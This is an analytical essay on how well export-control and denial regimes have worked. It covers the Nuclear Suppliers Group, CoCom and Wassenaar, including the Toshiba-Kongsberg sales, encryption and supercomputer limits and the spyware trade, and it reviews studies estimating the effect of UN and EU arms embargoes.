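South Korea began looking for a nuclear option in 1969, when President Nixon told allies to do more for their own defence. It approached Canada for reactors well suited to producing plutonium, and France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence analysts estimated that South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

The United States first tried to draw South Korea away from the French plant by proposing a multinational reprocessing centre. South Korean officials welcomed the idea because it gave them another offer to bargain with, so the Americans turned to the sellers. France agreed to withdraw in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors if South Korea bought the French plant, and the United States threatened to cut off funding for reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. By January 1976 South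 Korea was backing down, and the French deal fell through that year. South Korean scientists later tried enriching uranium in a laboratory, but they could not make enough there for a bomb. The government gave up the nuclear option by 1981.

South Korea is as clear a case of successful denial as the record offers, since it wanted to buy, the sellers were ready and the sale did not happen. It is less clear that the Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped the sale. South Korea was already backing away the month members adopted their guidelines, and the decisive threats and payments came from its protector, the United States, which had far less to threaten India with.

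Romania, under the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu, had more room to bargain. The Soviet Union offered it a reactor in 1967 on condition that it return the spent fuel, which contains plutonium. Romania turned to the West instead, and Canada's nuclear company offered such generous terms that its director general asked, "Are we that desperate?" Romania signed for five Canadian reactors. It also wanted hot cells, the shielded chambers where technicians can extract the plutonium, and negotiated for them with the United States and France at the same time.

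The new group did not stop that sale. In 1978 a French company supplied the hot cells at a much lower price than the American company's and with less intrusive inspections, and around 1985 Romanian scientists used them to extract plutonium. But Romania could not get the help it needed to turn a small laboratory into an industrial plant. After buying the French cells, it stopped shopping in the West, largely because its leaders feared that the group's members would demand inspections of all its nuclear sites.

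Gheorghe credits the stricter rules of the 1990s with making Romania abandon its plans for nuclear weapons. But Ceaușescu fell from power in December 1989, before those rules existed, and the new government had its own reasons to drop his plans. The evidence that the group delayed Romania is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made Romania give up.

### Was it the group, the treaty or experience?

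Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, accepts that the balance of power affects what buyers can get, but offers two simpler explanations for the same decline. One is the growth of the wider non-proliferation regime. Besides the NPT and the suppliers' committees, the regime came to include nuclear-weapon-free zones, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, and Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliged all countries to adopt export controls. The other is that suppliers learned from experience. In 1953 the United States launched Atoms for Peace, which offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounced the bomb. It understood only later what that technology made possible. India's test was a shock, and in Early's view no supplier will ever again share enrichment and reprocessing as freely as in the 1950s.

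These explanations are hard to separate because the treaty, the group and the lesson of 1974 all came within five years, but each implies a different pattern. If treaties and norms were the main cause, fewer governments should have tried to buy the technology. If the group was the main cause, governments should have kept trying and been refused. If suppliers learned from 1974, they should have held back even where no great power was pressing them, and should continue to do so when the great powers fall out.

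The South Korean case and the twelve interested states of the late 1970s are evidence that the group, or at least American pressure, made a difference, because governments were still trying to buy years after the NPT came into force. France's reluctance to join the group after India's test also counts against learning as a full explanation. The later fall in the number of interested states fits the wider regime better, because a refusal can stop a purchase but does not by itself explain why a government stops wanting a bomb. The best evidence would be a count of requests and refusals over time, which outsiders cannot make because members keep their denial notices confidential.

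Gheorghe may overemphasize rivalry. She treats 1975 to 1990 as a period of mild competition, but it includes the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the American grain embargo that followed. She also quotes the nuclear trade expert Mark Hibbs, who found that the two superpowers ran the group together throughout the Cold War despite their other disputes. If he is right, the great powers' shared interest in keeping the bomb from others may matter more than how well they get on.

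Gheorghe's theory implies that in a world with several rival great powers, sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology will rise sharply, and so will the number of states with nuclear weapons. To test this, Early proposed waiting 10 to 20 years. If this happens within that time, he wrote, her explanation will have proved better than the others.

### Where the rules bent

Before 1992, Pakistan and Iraq could get around the group's restrictions without buying a complete plant from a member. The Ford administration pressed France in 1976 to abandon a reprocessing plant for Pakistan, but Pakistan was also collecting parts and materials for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Members had no common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear-weapons uses, so a firm in one country might lawfully sell what another country's government had refused to export.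 Pakistan and Iraq also got supplies from smuggling networks.

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its declared material. Inspectors visited the declared sites, while Iraq built its weapons programme elsewhere, with foreign help. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 discovered the programme, and the United States then pushed the group's members to adopt the dual-use list and require full-scope safeguards. Because Iraq had already accepted full-scope safeguards, the more useful changes for a country like it were the dual-use list and the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA completed in 1997.

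The United States also tried to bring in outside suppliers, and Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa joined. By 2018, every country that had developed enrichment for power reactor fuel was a member, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). But Gheorghe names six states outside the group that could have sold enrichment or reprocessing technology: India, Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan. Pakistan's enrichment technology reached Iran and North Korea, partly through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

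Gheorghe sees these two cases as a sign of the group's strength, because neither country could get what it wanted from members and few others dared to buy from outsiders. That is a reasonable description of the market. But the group aims to deny access to the technology, and one outside supplier was enough to spread it to two of the governments that members most wanted to keep it from. North Korea also did not depend on Pakistan alone. It made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 2006, in its own reactor. The physicist R. Scott Kemp has argued that states can also build centrifuges without much outside help.

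In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation, from the condition of full-scope safeguards. India still had nuclear weapons and still refused to join the NPT, but the United States had negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with it and urged the other members to agree to the exemption. India could then buy reactors and fuel for civilian sites under inspection while keeping its military sites closed to inspectors. Fuel bought abroad for power stations may also leave more of a country's own uranium for bombs. India later signed an Additional Protocol, but critics consider it weak, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American advocacy organisation. The Bush administration had argued that the agreement would lead to sales of American reactors, but no US company has sold India one since.

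China has gone further by selling reactors to Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and no full-scope safeguards, and which never received a waiver from the group. China joined in 2004 and has defended later sales under the exception for older contracts, saying they are part of cooperation agreed before it joined. Gheorghe thinks the sales undermine one of the group's main rules. In *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the country's nuclear export controls as stringent and the group as an important barrier to proliferation. No other member has been able to make China stop, because the guidelines are voluntary and any collective response would need China's consent.

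Both exceptions concern reactors for countries that already had the bomb. They weakened the principle that states outside the NPT should not get its benefits, but they did not give a new country the means to make bomb material.

Rivalry has also blocked decisions about membership. The group began considering India's admission in 2011, with support from the United States and Russia. China has opposed India's admission and favours Pakistan's. Because the group decides by consensus, both countries remain outside it. Both can export sensitive technology without the obligations that members accept.

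### The Saudi agreement of 2026

The group turned 50 in 2025 and still functions. Tropepi reported that members updated their control lists after each annual meeting from 2023 to 2025. In 2024 they completed a five-year review of enrichment technology and left the rules for new enrichment methods unchanged. Russia and the United States both remain members despite the war in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) suggests that the treaty behind the group is in worse shape.

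The most serious challenge to the rule on enrichment has come from the United States, which did more than any other country to establish it. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince has said his country would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. The agreement calls for a two-year study of uranium enrichment. If both governments then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could have an enrichment plant using American technology. The plant could enrich uranium to 5 percent at first, and to as much as 20 percent after a further study. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

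Parts of the plan follow the group's guidelines. The 20 percent ceiling is the one suppliers are meant to seek, and the agreement rules out sharing centrifuge designs. Under one option, Americans would build and run the plant themselves, so that Saudi Arabia would have no direct access to the technology (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*).

Other parts of the agreement do not fit the group's guidelines. It does not require the Additional Protocol, which Saudi Arabia has refused to adopt. It relies instead on a bilateral arrangement under which IAEA inspectors would visit sites where the two countries work together, but apparently not undeclared ones. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration's own assessment found that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive export controls, which the 2016 guidelines also require for such a sale.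 The public version of that assessment does not discuss the departure from the guidelines.

Supporters of the agreement commonly argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply Saudi Arabia with fewer safeguards. PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn* quotes a document sent to Congress that makes the related point that competitors have profited from American inaction. Similar reasoning led Washington and Moscow to compete for India's business in the 1950s.

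The Arms Control Association doubts that Russia or China would step in. Neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment or reprocessing technology, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear matters. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, and a customer that enriches its own uranium needs less of that fuel. Refusing to sell an enrichment plant therefore costs such a company little and may even make it money. This commercial reason for restraint, which sellers of rifles or grain do not have, may explain part of the group's record.

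In 2019, Gheorghe identified Saudi Arabia as the place where the group might fail. She expected China to offer lenient terms, and the United States and Russia to relax their conditions in response. The United States has since relaxed its conditions. As far as the public record shows, no rival had yet offered Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant, so fear of competition was enough to prompt the change. The change is also evidence against Early's suggestion that suppliers had learned a permanent lesson.

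The agreement has not yet led to a transfer. President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August for a 90-day review. He had announced that it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to enrich uranium by itself or with another supplier.

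## Did CoCom and Wassenaar hold for machines, computers and software?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group withholds a few kinds of plant that hardly anyone can build. CoCom tried to control a much wider range of goods. From 1950, its members tried to stop the Soviet bloc from buying machine tools, computers and electronics that Western factories and offices used every day. The Wassenaar Arrangement took over much of this work in 1996, but without the rule that had given CoCom most of its force.

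### A veto over sales and a veto over lists

That rule let any member veto an individual sale. Wrubel (1989) describes how it worked in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*. Members kept three lists, covering nuclear goods, weapons and dual-use industrial goods. A government that wanted to let a company sell a listed item to Moscow had to ask the other members for an exception, and a single objection stopped the sale. But for roughly the less sensitive half of the industrial list, each government could decide by itself.

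A supplier that expects others to sell has little reason to hold back. CoCom's veto solved much of this problem, because a member that vetoed a sale knew that no other member could make that sale without breaking the agreement.

But the veto applied only to sales that governments chose to report. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, asked to export ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind when it learned that the Soviets could get such presses from France, and took the case to CoCom. Investigators found that the French had already exported the machines without asking anyone. France never admitted the sale, so CoCom turned Cyril Bath down and the company lost the business.

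CoCom could do little about this. It was not based on a treaty and had no penalties for members that ignored it. Its secretariat had about a dozen people and an annual budget of around $500,000. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, which never joined, sold the Soviet bloc some listed products themselves and served as routes for others. Wrubel adds that until the Toshiba case the United States overlooked its allies' evasions because it feared that pressing them would break up the committee.

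Wassenaar's members also agree on lists by consensus, and NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that they must maintain national export controls like those of the old CoCom countries. But each government decides alone whether to approve a sale. Members report some of their refusals to one another. If a government approves a sensitive dual-use sale that another member has refused within the past three years, it should tell the others within 60 days, though the goods may have left by then.

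| | CoCom | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed target | Communist states | None |
| Adding an item to the lists | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Selling a sensitive listed item | Every member must agree | The seller's government decides |
| After one member refuses a sale | No other member should make it | Another member may make it, but should report some such sales |
| Penalty for a member that breaks the rules | None | None |

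### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sales

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began in 1980, when Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, sought machines to cut ship propellers. Smoother propellers are quieter, which makes submarines harder to track. Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which then approached the Toshiba Machine Company, 50.8 percent owned by the electronics company Toshiba Corporation. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided the cutting tools and software for designing propellers.

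King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) sets out what Toshiba Machine sold:

| Machines | Date | Price | How the company described them | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four propeller mills with nine axes | April 1981 | $17.4 million | Two-axis machines for an electricity utility | First two installed by December 1983 |
| Four propeller mills with five axes | April 1983 | $10.7 million | Drilling machines | By late 1984 |

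CoCom barred sales of milling machines that could control more than two axes at once. An axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn the tool or the workpiece. Each nine-axis machine stood two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across.

CoCom's other members had no chance to veto the sale, because the application was for two-axis machines, which needed no exception. Officials at Japan's trade ministry did not question the application or notice that the company had shipped something else. Japanese newspapers later reported that ministry staff had written a memo advising Toshiba Machine on how to get around the rules. In Norway, only six officials oversaw the country's export licensing system.

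Accounts conflict on how the violation was discovered. Japanese officials said that Kazuo Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office, demanded money in December 1985 to keep quiet and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said that they had pieced the story together from several clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account in the agency's journal, dates the first intelligence to early or mid-1986. Japan rejected two American approaches in 1986, relying the second time on information from Toshiba itself. Norway began a serious investigation after the United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in January 1987. Japan admitted the violation only after the story reached the American press that spring.

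By that time Japan's three-year statute of limitations had run out on the sale of the machines, so a Tokyo court could convict Toshiba Machine and two executives only for supplying parts and software afterwards. It fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,700, and suspended both men's prison sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The fine was less than 0.1% of the price of the eight machines.

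Other penalties were more severe. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and King's College London estimates that the ban cost the company over $100 million in business. C. Itoh was barred from selling machine tools to those countries for three months, and Wako Koeki received a letter of reprimand. The chairman and president of Toshiba Machine's parent company, Toshiba Corporation, resigned, although the parent company said it had known nothing. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager with giving false information to licensing officials.

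Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba imports for up to five years. The Reagan administration opposed the ban, as did large American companies that relied on Toshiba parts. Apple, for example, had no other source for one of its printers. In August 1988, Congress finally passed a narrower law that banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred their parent companies from US government contracts for the same period.

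The affair did change how Japan policed its exports. The government raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, extended the limitation period and planned to increase its CoCom inspectors from 34 to 80. Nearly three years after the scandal, a study for the US National Academies found that Japan was committed to a far more rigorous system than it had ever had. By then communist governments were falling across eastern Europe, and CoCom was losing its purpose.

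### The French sales

Toshiba Machine was not the first to sell the Soviets such machines. Its employees reported seeing milling machines from a French company, Forest Line, when they went to install their own in 1983 (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*). Norwegian police also found that Kongsberg had supplied 140 computer controllers that reached the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984. Most had gone first to companies in other European countries, which attached them to their own machines and re-exported them (Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*).

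Forest Line's sales continued until at least 1986 and included huge machines that could make aircraft fuselages and jet engine turbine blades. The company allegedly obtained its licences with false applications, much as Toshiba Machine had. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of trade security, said there was "much more involved than the Toshiba case" in an investigation he did not name, which other officials identified as the French one. French police arrested four people in spring 1988, including Forest Line's president, but nobody had gone on trial by August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union*. Congress passed no sanctions against Forest Line.

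France's cooperation explains some of this leniency. Bryen called the help from the foreign government concerned "splendid", whereas Japan had spent a year denying everything. The CIA officer's account also suggests that some in Congress used the Toshiba evidence to feed anti-Japanese anger that the trade deficit had already stirred up. If so, the size of the penalty depended partly on the seller's nationality. A company weighing an illegal sale could not have predicted that, so the penalty was a poor deterrent.

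### Did the machines cost the United States $30 billion?

The most quoted figure in the Toshiba case comes from an anonymous Pentagon source in Tokyo, who was describing a secret assessment. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, the source said that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next 15 to 20 years to counteract this. Other estimates collected by King's College London range from $1 billion to $100 billion.

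The estimates varied a hundredfold, so nobody really knew. The $30 billion figure was also a forecast of American military spending, and some of the people quoting it wanted that spending. The CIA officer recalls that many in the Defense Department leaked the agency's findings to argue for sharp increases in submarine funding.

The dates fit the claim badly. The Japanese defence critic Hideo Aoki wrote that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since around 1980. Kumagai, who went with Toshiba Machine's technicians as their interpreter, said that the machines were not installed and fully tested until the autumn of 1984, but the Soviet navy had already launched the first of its quiet Akula-class submarines by the middle of that year. According to King's College London, the first two machines were in place by December 1983, which would still have left only months to make a propeller before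 the launch. The American naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had any effect on the Akula or the Sierra, the other new class.

Quieting a submarine also involves much more than its propellers. Polmar pointed to mountings that absorb engine vibration, quieter reactor pumps and smoother water flow past the hull. National Security Journal's *Russia's Victor III-Class Submarine Has a Message for the U.S. Navy* describes an earlier class as already alarmingly quiet in the late 1970s, and attributes this to secrets sold by the American spy John Walker. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000), a history of anti-submarine warfare, dates "acoustic parity" between the two navies from 1980.

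American officials disputed this. One told the Los Angeles Times that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in", but the newspaper later found that US authorities had contradicted one another on the point. Polmar himself expected the machines to do harm in the long run, by letting the Soviets make good propellers faster and more cheaply. That seems the most likely harm from the sale, which probably had little to do with the quiet submarines that had already alarmed Washington.

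### What CoCom did to Soviet computing

CoCom's record looks better for computers, although many shipments still got through. In 1983 customs officers in Hamburg intercepted 50 tons of parts for an advanced American computer. Ten days later Swedish officers seized another 100 tons. The buyers had acquired the parts legally and shipped them to a private firm in South Africa. The Insider links the diversion to Soviet intelligence. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) relays a French magazine's report that a Paris export firm had sold the Soviets equipment for making microchips. The firm's president denied any illegal exports.

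Soviet engineers also copied Western designs. Their RIAD mainframes imitated IBM's System/360, but the first appeared in 1972, about seven years after IBM began delivering the original. Their Agat personal computer followed the Apple II by about as long.

Bryen said in 1988 that the American lead in microelectronics and computers had grown to between seven and nine years, from 18 months in 1981-82. He was judging a policy he had helped to run. He also cited the Soviet Union's failure to build the factories and supporting industry it needed, which had little to do with CoCom. But CoCom added to this weakness by making it harder to buy equipment for manufacturing in volume, and stolen designs and smuggled machines were less useful to a country that could not do so.

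### Wassenaar with Russia inside

CoCom targeted Russia, but Russia helped found Wassenaar, where it can veto any change to the control lists. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, calls Russia's admission a political compromise that has made it harder to add new technologies, such as advanced surveillance software.

The problem became acute after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the lists. Russia has also blocked new members, including Montenegro, which says it has met every condition (The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*, 2025). The other members cannot expel Russia, because that too would need its vote. An analysis reported by WorldECR (2024) found that Russia values its seat partly as a way to keep the arrangement from being directed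 against it.

Russia's blocking was within the rules, because the consensus rule gives every member a veto, although Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) list it under non-compliance in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Some of the delay was due to the pandemic, which made the plenary of late 2022 the first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

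Other members have responded by writing the blocked controls into their own laws. Spain did so in 2023, and France, Britain and Canada in 2024. In September 2024 the United States added quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips and certain metal 3D printers to its national list. It let exporters send many of these goods without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. A year later the European Union added such items to the common list that binds all its members. US controls on AI chips for China also began outside Wassenaar.

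The result resembles a smaller supplier group without Russia. It can act faster, and the American licence exemption gives other countries a commercial reason to join. But it has no secretariat, and a government that tightens its list can't be sure that others will adopt the same wording or apply it as strictly.

Wassenaar continues to function for less contested goods. At the plenary of 3-4 December 2025, members updated the entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They removed from the control list some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they also "reviewed the progress" of membership applications, but the number of members stayed at 42. The statement mentions no agreement on quantum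 computers or advanced chips. Members scheduled their next plenary for December 2026.

Russia therefore helps maintain a list of goods that many other Wassenaar members now refuse to sell it. They coordinate those refusals through sanctions, on which Russia has no vote.

### Encryption and the count of foreign products

A control can also fail because buyers no longer need the sellers who obey it. American law had a test for this, called foreign availability. Officials asked whether a product of comparable quality was available from abroad in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. In such cases, the target loses little in quality or price, and the control mainly shifts sales from American companies to foreign ones.

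Encryption software was the most public trial of that test. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try. In the early 1990s the United States let companies export mass-market software freely only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits. It wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign communications, so the limit was in effect aimed at everyone abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the right one in three and a half hours using some 250 ordinary computers.

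Substitutes appeared quickly. PGP, a free American program for encrypting email, spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. By 1995 two programmers in Australia had written SSLeay, a free, full-strength version of the encryption used in web browsers. When the American company Netscape published its browser's source code in March 1998, it removed the encryption to comply with the law. Programmers outside the United States put strong encryption back within a day.

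In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, 149 more than a survey had found 18 months earlier. The count is a poor measure of quality, and only 167 of the products were known to use one of five strong algorithms. But a buyer needs only one good product, and the researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

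The United States tried to close the gap by getting other countries to adopt similar limits. In December 1998 it persuaded Wassenaar's members to control mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. The agreement exempted software in the public domain, which covered free programs like SSLeay. The United States dropped most of its own limits in January 2000, and Wassenaar removed the 64-bit limit that December.

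*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a 1996 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, concluded that the controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption. Most people used whatever came with their software, and companies often shipped a weak version worldwide to avoid maintaining two. A government or criminal group willing to install another program could still get strong encryption, so the controls worked best against people who were not trying to get around them. They also left a security weakness behind. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use the old export-grade keys.

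### Supercomputers and the moving threshold

Supercomputers should have been easier to control than software. In the 1980s a handful of American and Japanese companies made them, each machine cost millions of dollars, and buyers needed the maker's engineers to keep it running. Governments based their controls on speed, which the United States measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

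The trouble was that ordinary computers kept reaching the threshold. For civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia, the United States raised it as follows:

| Date of decision | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Military buyers faced a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS until 1999. That year Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded this limit, and ran an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks.

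Raising the threshold kept pace with the power of single computers, but not with that of computers linked together. In 1994 NASA researchers linked 16 ordinary processors into a cluster that worked as one machine, and other laboratories soon built larger ones. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that the controls did not address clustering at all. A buyer could lawfully import many computers below the threshold and connect them.

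Diversion was also a problem. In 1998 IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and paid $8.5 million in fines, over 500 times Toshiba Machine's fine.

India decided to build its own supercomputer after the United States refused to sell it a powerful Cray in the mid-1980s. The United States later supplied a smaller model for weather forecasting, under supervision. In 1988 the Indian government set up a new centre, C-DAC, and gave it three years to produce an alternative. C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The machine had 256 processors and a peak speed of about 1 billion arithmetic operations per second, while Cray's leading machine of 1988 reached about 2.7 billion with eight processors.

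Peak speeds also overstate the performance of a design like PARAM's, because programmers have to divide each problem among hundreds of slow processors, and some problems divide badly. India had designed the computer around a British processor it could still buy. This was a smaller achievement than making everything itself, but it was enough to get round the refusal for many uses.

Goswami concludes that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage. India's rocket programme supports that view better than its PARAM supercomputer does. In computing, the refusal delayed India by several years and left it with a slower machine, though India could run it without American permission.

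### Intrusion software and the spyware trade

Wassenaar's members agreed on a list of spyware controls but not on which buyers to refuse. In 2013 they added systems for delivering and controlling "intrusion software", which secretly takes data from a phone or computer, and equipment for monitoring internet traffic. Reports had shown European companies selling such tools to Middle Eastern governments that used them against dissidents.

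Wassenaar members were slow to implement the control. European Union members began requiring licences at the end of 2014. When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2015, security researchers objected that its wording would also cover the tools they used to find and report flaws. Wassenaar members narrowed the control in 2017, and the American version took effect only in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

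A licence requirement also doesn't stop a sale if the government grants the licence. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general licence to export to many countries. In July 2015 a hacker published emails showing that the company's customers had included Sudan and Ethiopia, and Italy withdrew the licence the following year. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence.

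The best-known vendor, NSO Group, is based in Israel, which follows Wassenaar's lists but is not a member. NSO's product, Pegasus, can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything, and Israel's defence ministry approved its exports. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which stops American companies from supplying it without a licence. The listing made NSO's business harder by cutting off American technology and frightening lenders and customers, but it did not forbid any government to buy Pegasus.

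A substitute for Pegasus was already on the market. In December 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that two government customers had infected the phone of Ayman Nour, an exiled Egyptian politician, at the same time, one with Pegasus and the other with a rival called Predator. Predator was less capable because its victims had to click on a link. The United States listed its makers, Cytrox and Intellexa, in July 2023 and imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder in 2024.

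The gap in quality did not last either. In January 2025, a little over three years after NSO was listed, WhatsApp said that spyware from Paragon, another company founded in Israel, had targeted about 90 of its users. Researchers found that the attack required no click. Spyware is easier to replace than a propeller mill because a new vendor mainly needs skilled programmers and undisclosed software flaws, which brokers sell. Google's security researchers said in 2024 that they were tracking about 40 companies in the trade.

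## Do arms embargoes reduce the flow of weapons?

A UN arms embargo binds far more sellers than CoCom or Wassenaar ever did, because every UN member must obey it. The Security Council and other bodies have imposed enough embargoes for researchers to estimate an average effect. Most studies find that the target's recorded imports fall, often by a third or more, but they disagree about how much of the missing supply arrives by another route.

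### The UN embargoes of 1990 to 2006

Fruchart and colleagues sorted the 27 mandatory UN embargoes of this period by purpose. Sixteen aimed to push warring parties towards a settlement and five to strengthen a legitimate government. The other six addressed threats to global security, such as the Taliban. For each year of each embargo, the researchers judged whether the target's conduct had improved. They linked the embargo to an improvement in only about a quarter of these observations.

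That figure is hard to interpret because wars also calm down for other reasons. UN peacekeepers were present in 17 of the 27 cases and seemed to help in many of them. The target's leadership changed suddenly or by force in 12 cases, and in seven of these, better conduct was closely associated with the change.

The weapons that got through were mainly small arms and ammunition. Many came from surplus stocks in Europe, through brokers and corrupt officials who used forged papers. In parts of West Africa, targets briefly behaved better after reported seizures of such weapons, then resumed fighting once they found new supplies. This is one of the few direct signs that a shortage of weapons can restrain a target.

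The researchers also studied 21 cases in which the Security Council or one of its permanent members publicly threatened an embargo. In nine, at least one permanent member gave the target military support after the threat. The researchers considered only five threats credible, meaning that no permanent member had armed the target or publicly opposed the embargo. Even so, the Council imposed a mandatory embargo within a year in 16 cases. It therefore banned arms sales in at least four cases where a permanent member had just been helping the target.

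### Do sellers cut their own exports?

Jennifer Erickson found in a 2013 *Journal of Peace Research* article that embargoes restrained exports of both small arms and major weapons between 1981 and 2004, according to Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti (2022) in *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons*. Bove and Böhmelt write that, in her account, states often comply even without a threat of punishment, partly because open violations damage their reputation. Reputational damage is part of the penalty s in the supplier's calculation set out earlier, so it can deter a government that expects others to sell.

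Moore (2010) used public records of transfers between states to study violations of UN embargoes. He found that most exporters complied, and that those that openly broke embargoes did so to send a political signal or advance their interests. During the embargo on Yugoslavia, for example, Russia and Britain supplied missiles and combat aircraft engines to the embargoed forces. Compliance was worse in earlier decades. Schulze, Pamp and Thurner (2017) found that UN embargoes did not make West Germany less likely to export arms to the targets during the Cold War.

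Baronchelli and colleagues measured how far trade in small arms and light weapons falls. The category runs from pistols and rifles to mortars and portable missiles, and includes ammunition. They collected 79,245 yearly records of exports between 9,275 pairs of countries from 1990 to 2017, mostly from customs reports to the UN. Their tool was a gravity model, the standard way to explain trade between two countries by features such as their wealth and the barriers between them. In simplified form, it is

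ln(trade) = β × (buyer under embargo) + γ × (number of buyer's neighbours under embargo) + controls + pair effect + year effect.

The controls include the buyer's military spending and whether it is fighting a civil war. The pair effect accounts for anything permanent about two countries, such as the distance between them, so the model compares each pair's trade during an embargo with the same pair's trade at other times. Because the model uses logarithms, an embargo changes trade by a factor of e^β. The estimated β was −0.398, which gives a factor of 0.67, so embargoes were associated with a 33 percent fall in trade.

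The estimates differed by who had imposed the embargo:

| Embargo | Fall in all small arms | Fall in military small arms |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 33% | 33% |
| European Union | 37% | 35% |
| United Nations | 21%, not significant | 27%, weakly significant |

Baronchelli and colleagues conclude that UN embargoes are ineffective against the trade in small arms as a whole. They argue that the EU, a smaller and more uniform group, finds it easier to agree on a policy and punish members that ignore it. That fits the theory that small organisations are better at securing cooperation, but the statistics do not fully support the conclusion. The margin of error for UN embargoes runs from a 44 percent fall to a 10 percent rise, which covers most of the range for EU embargoes, a fall of 19 to 51 percent.

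The two sets of embargoes also overlap. UN embargoes cover 1.8 percent of the records, EU embargoes 3.7 percent, and embargoes of any kind only 4.1 percent, so at least two-thirds of the records under a UN embargo must also be under an EU embargo. The comparison is therefore largely between targets embargoed by both organisations and targets embargoed by the EU but not the UN, and it provides little evidence of how well a UN embargo would work alone.

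Another weakness is that governments might find it easier to embargo countries that buy few weapons anyway. To check for this, the researchers gave more weight to countries that resembled the embargoed ones but were not under embargo, and found similar results. The main estimates may even understate the fall in trade, because they use only years in which a seller and buyer recorded some trade. If the seller stops completely, the pair drops out of the data instead of counting as a fall of 100 percent.

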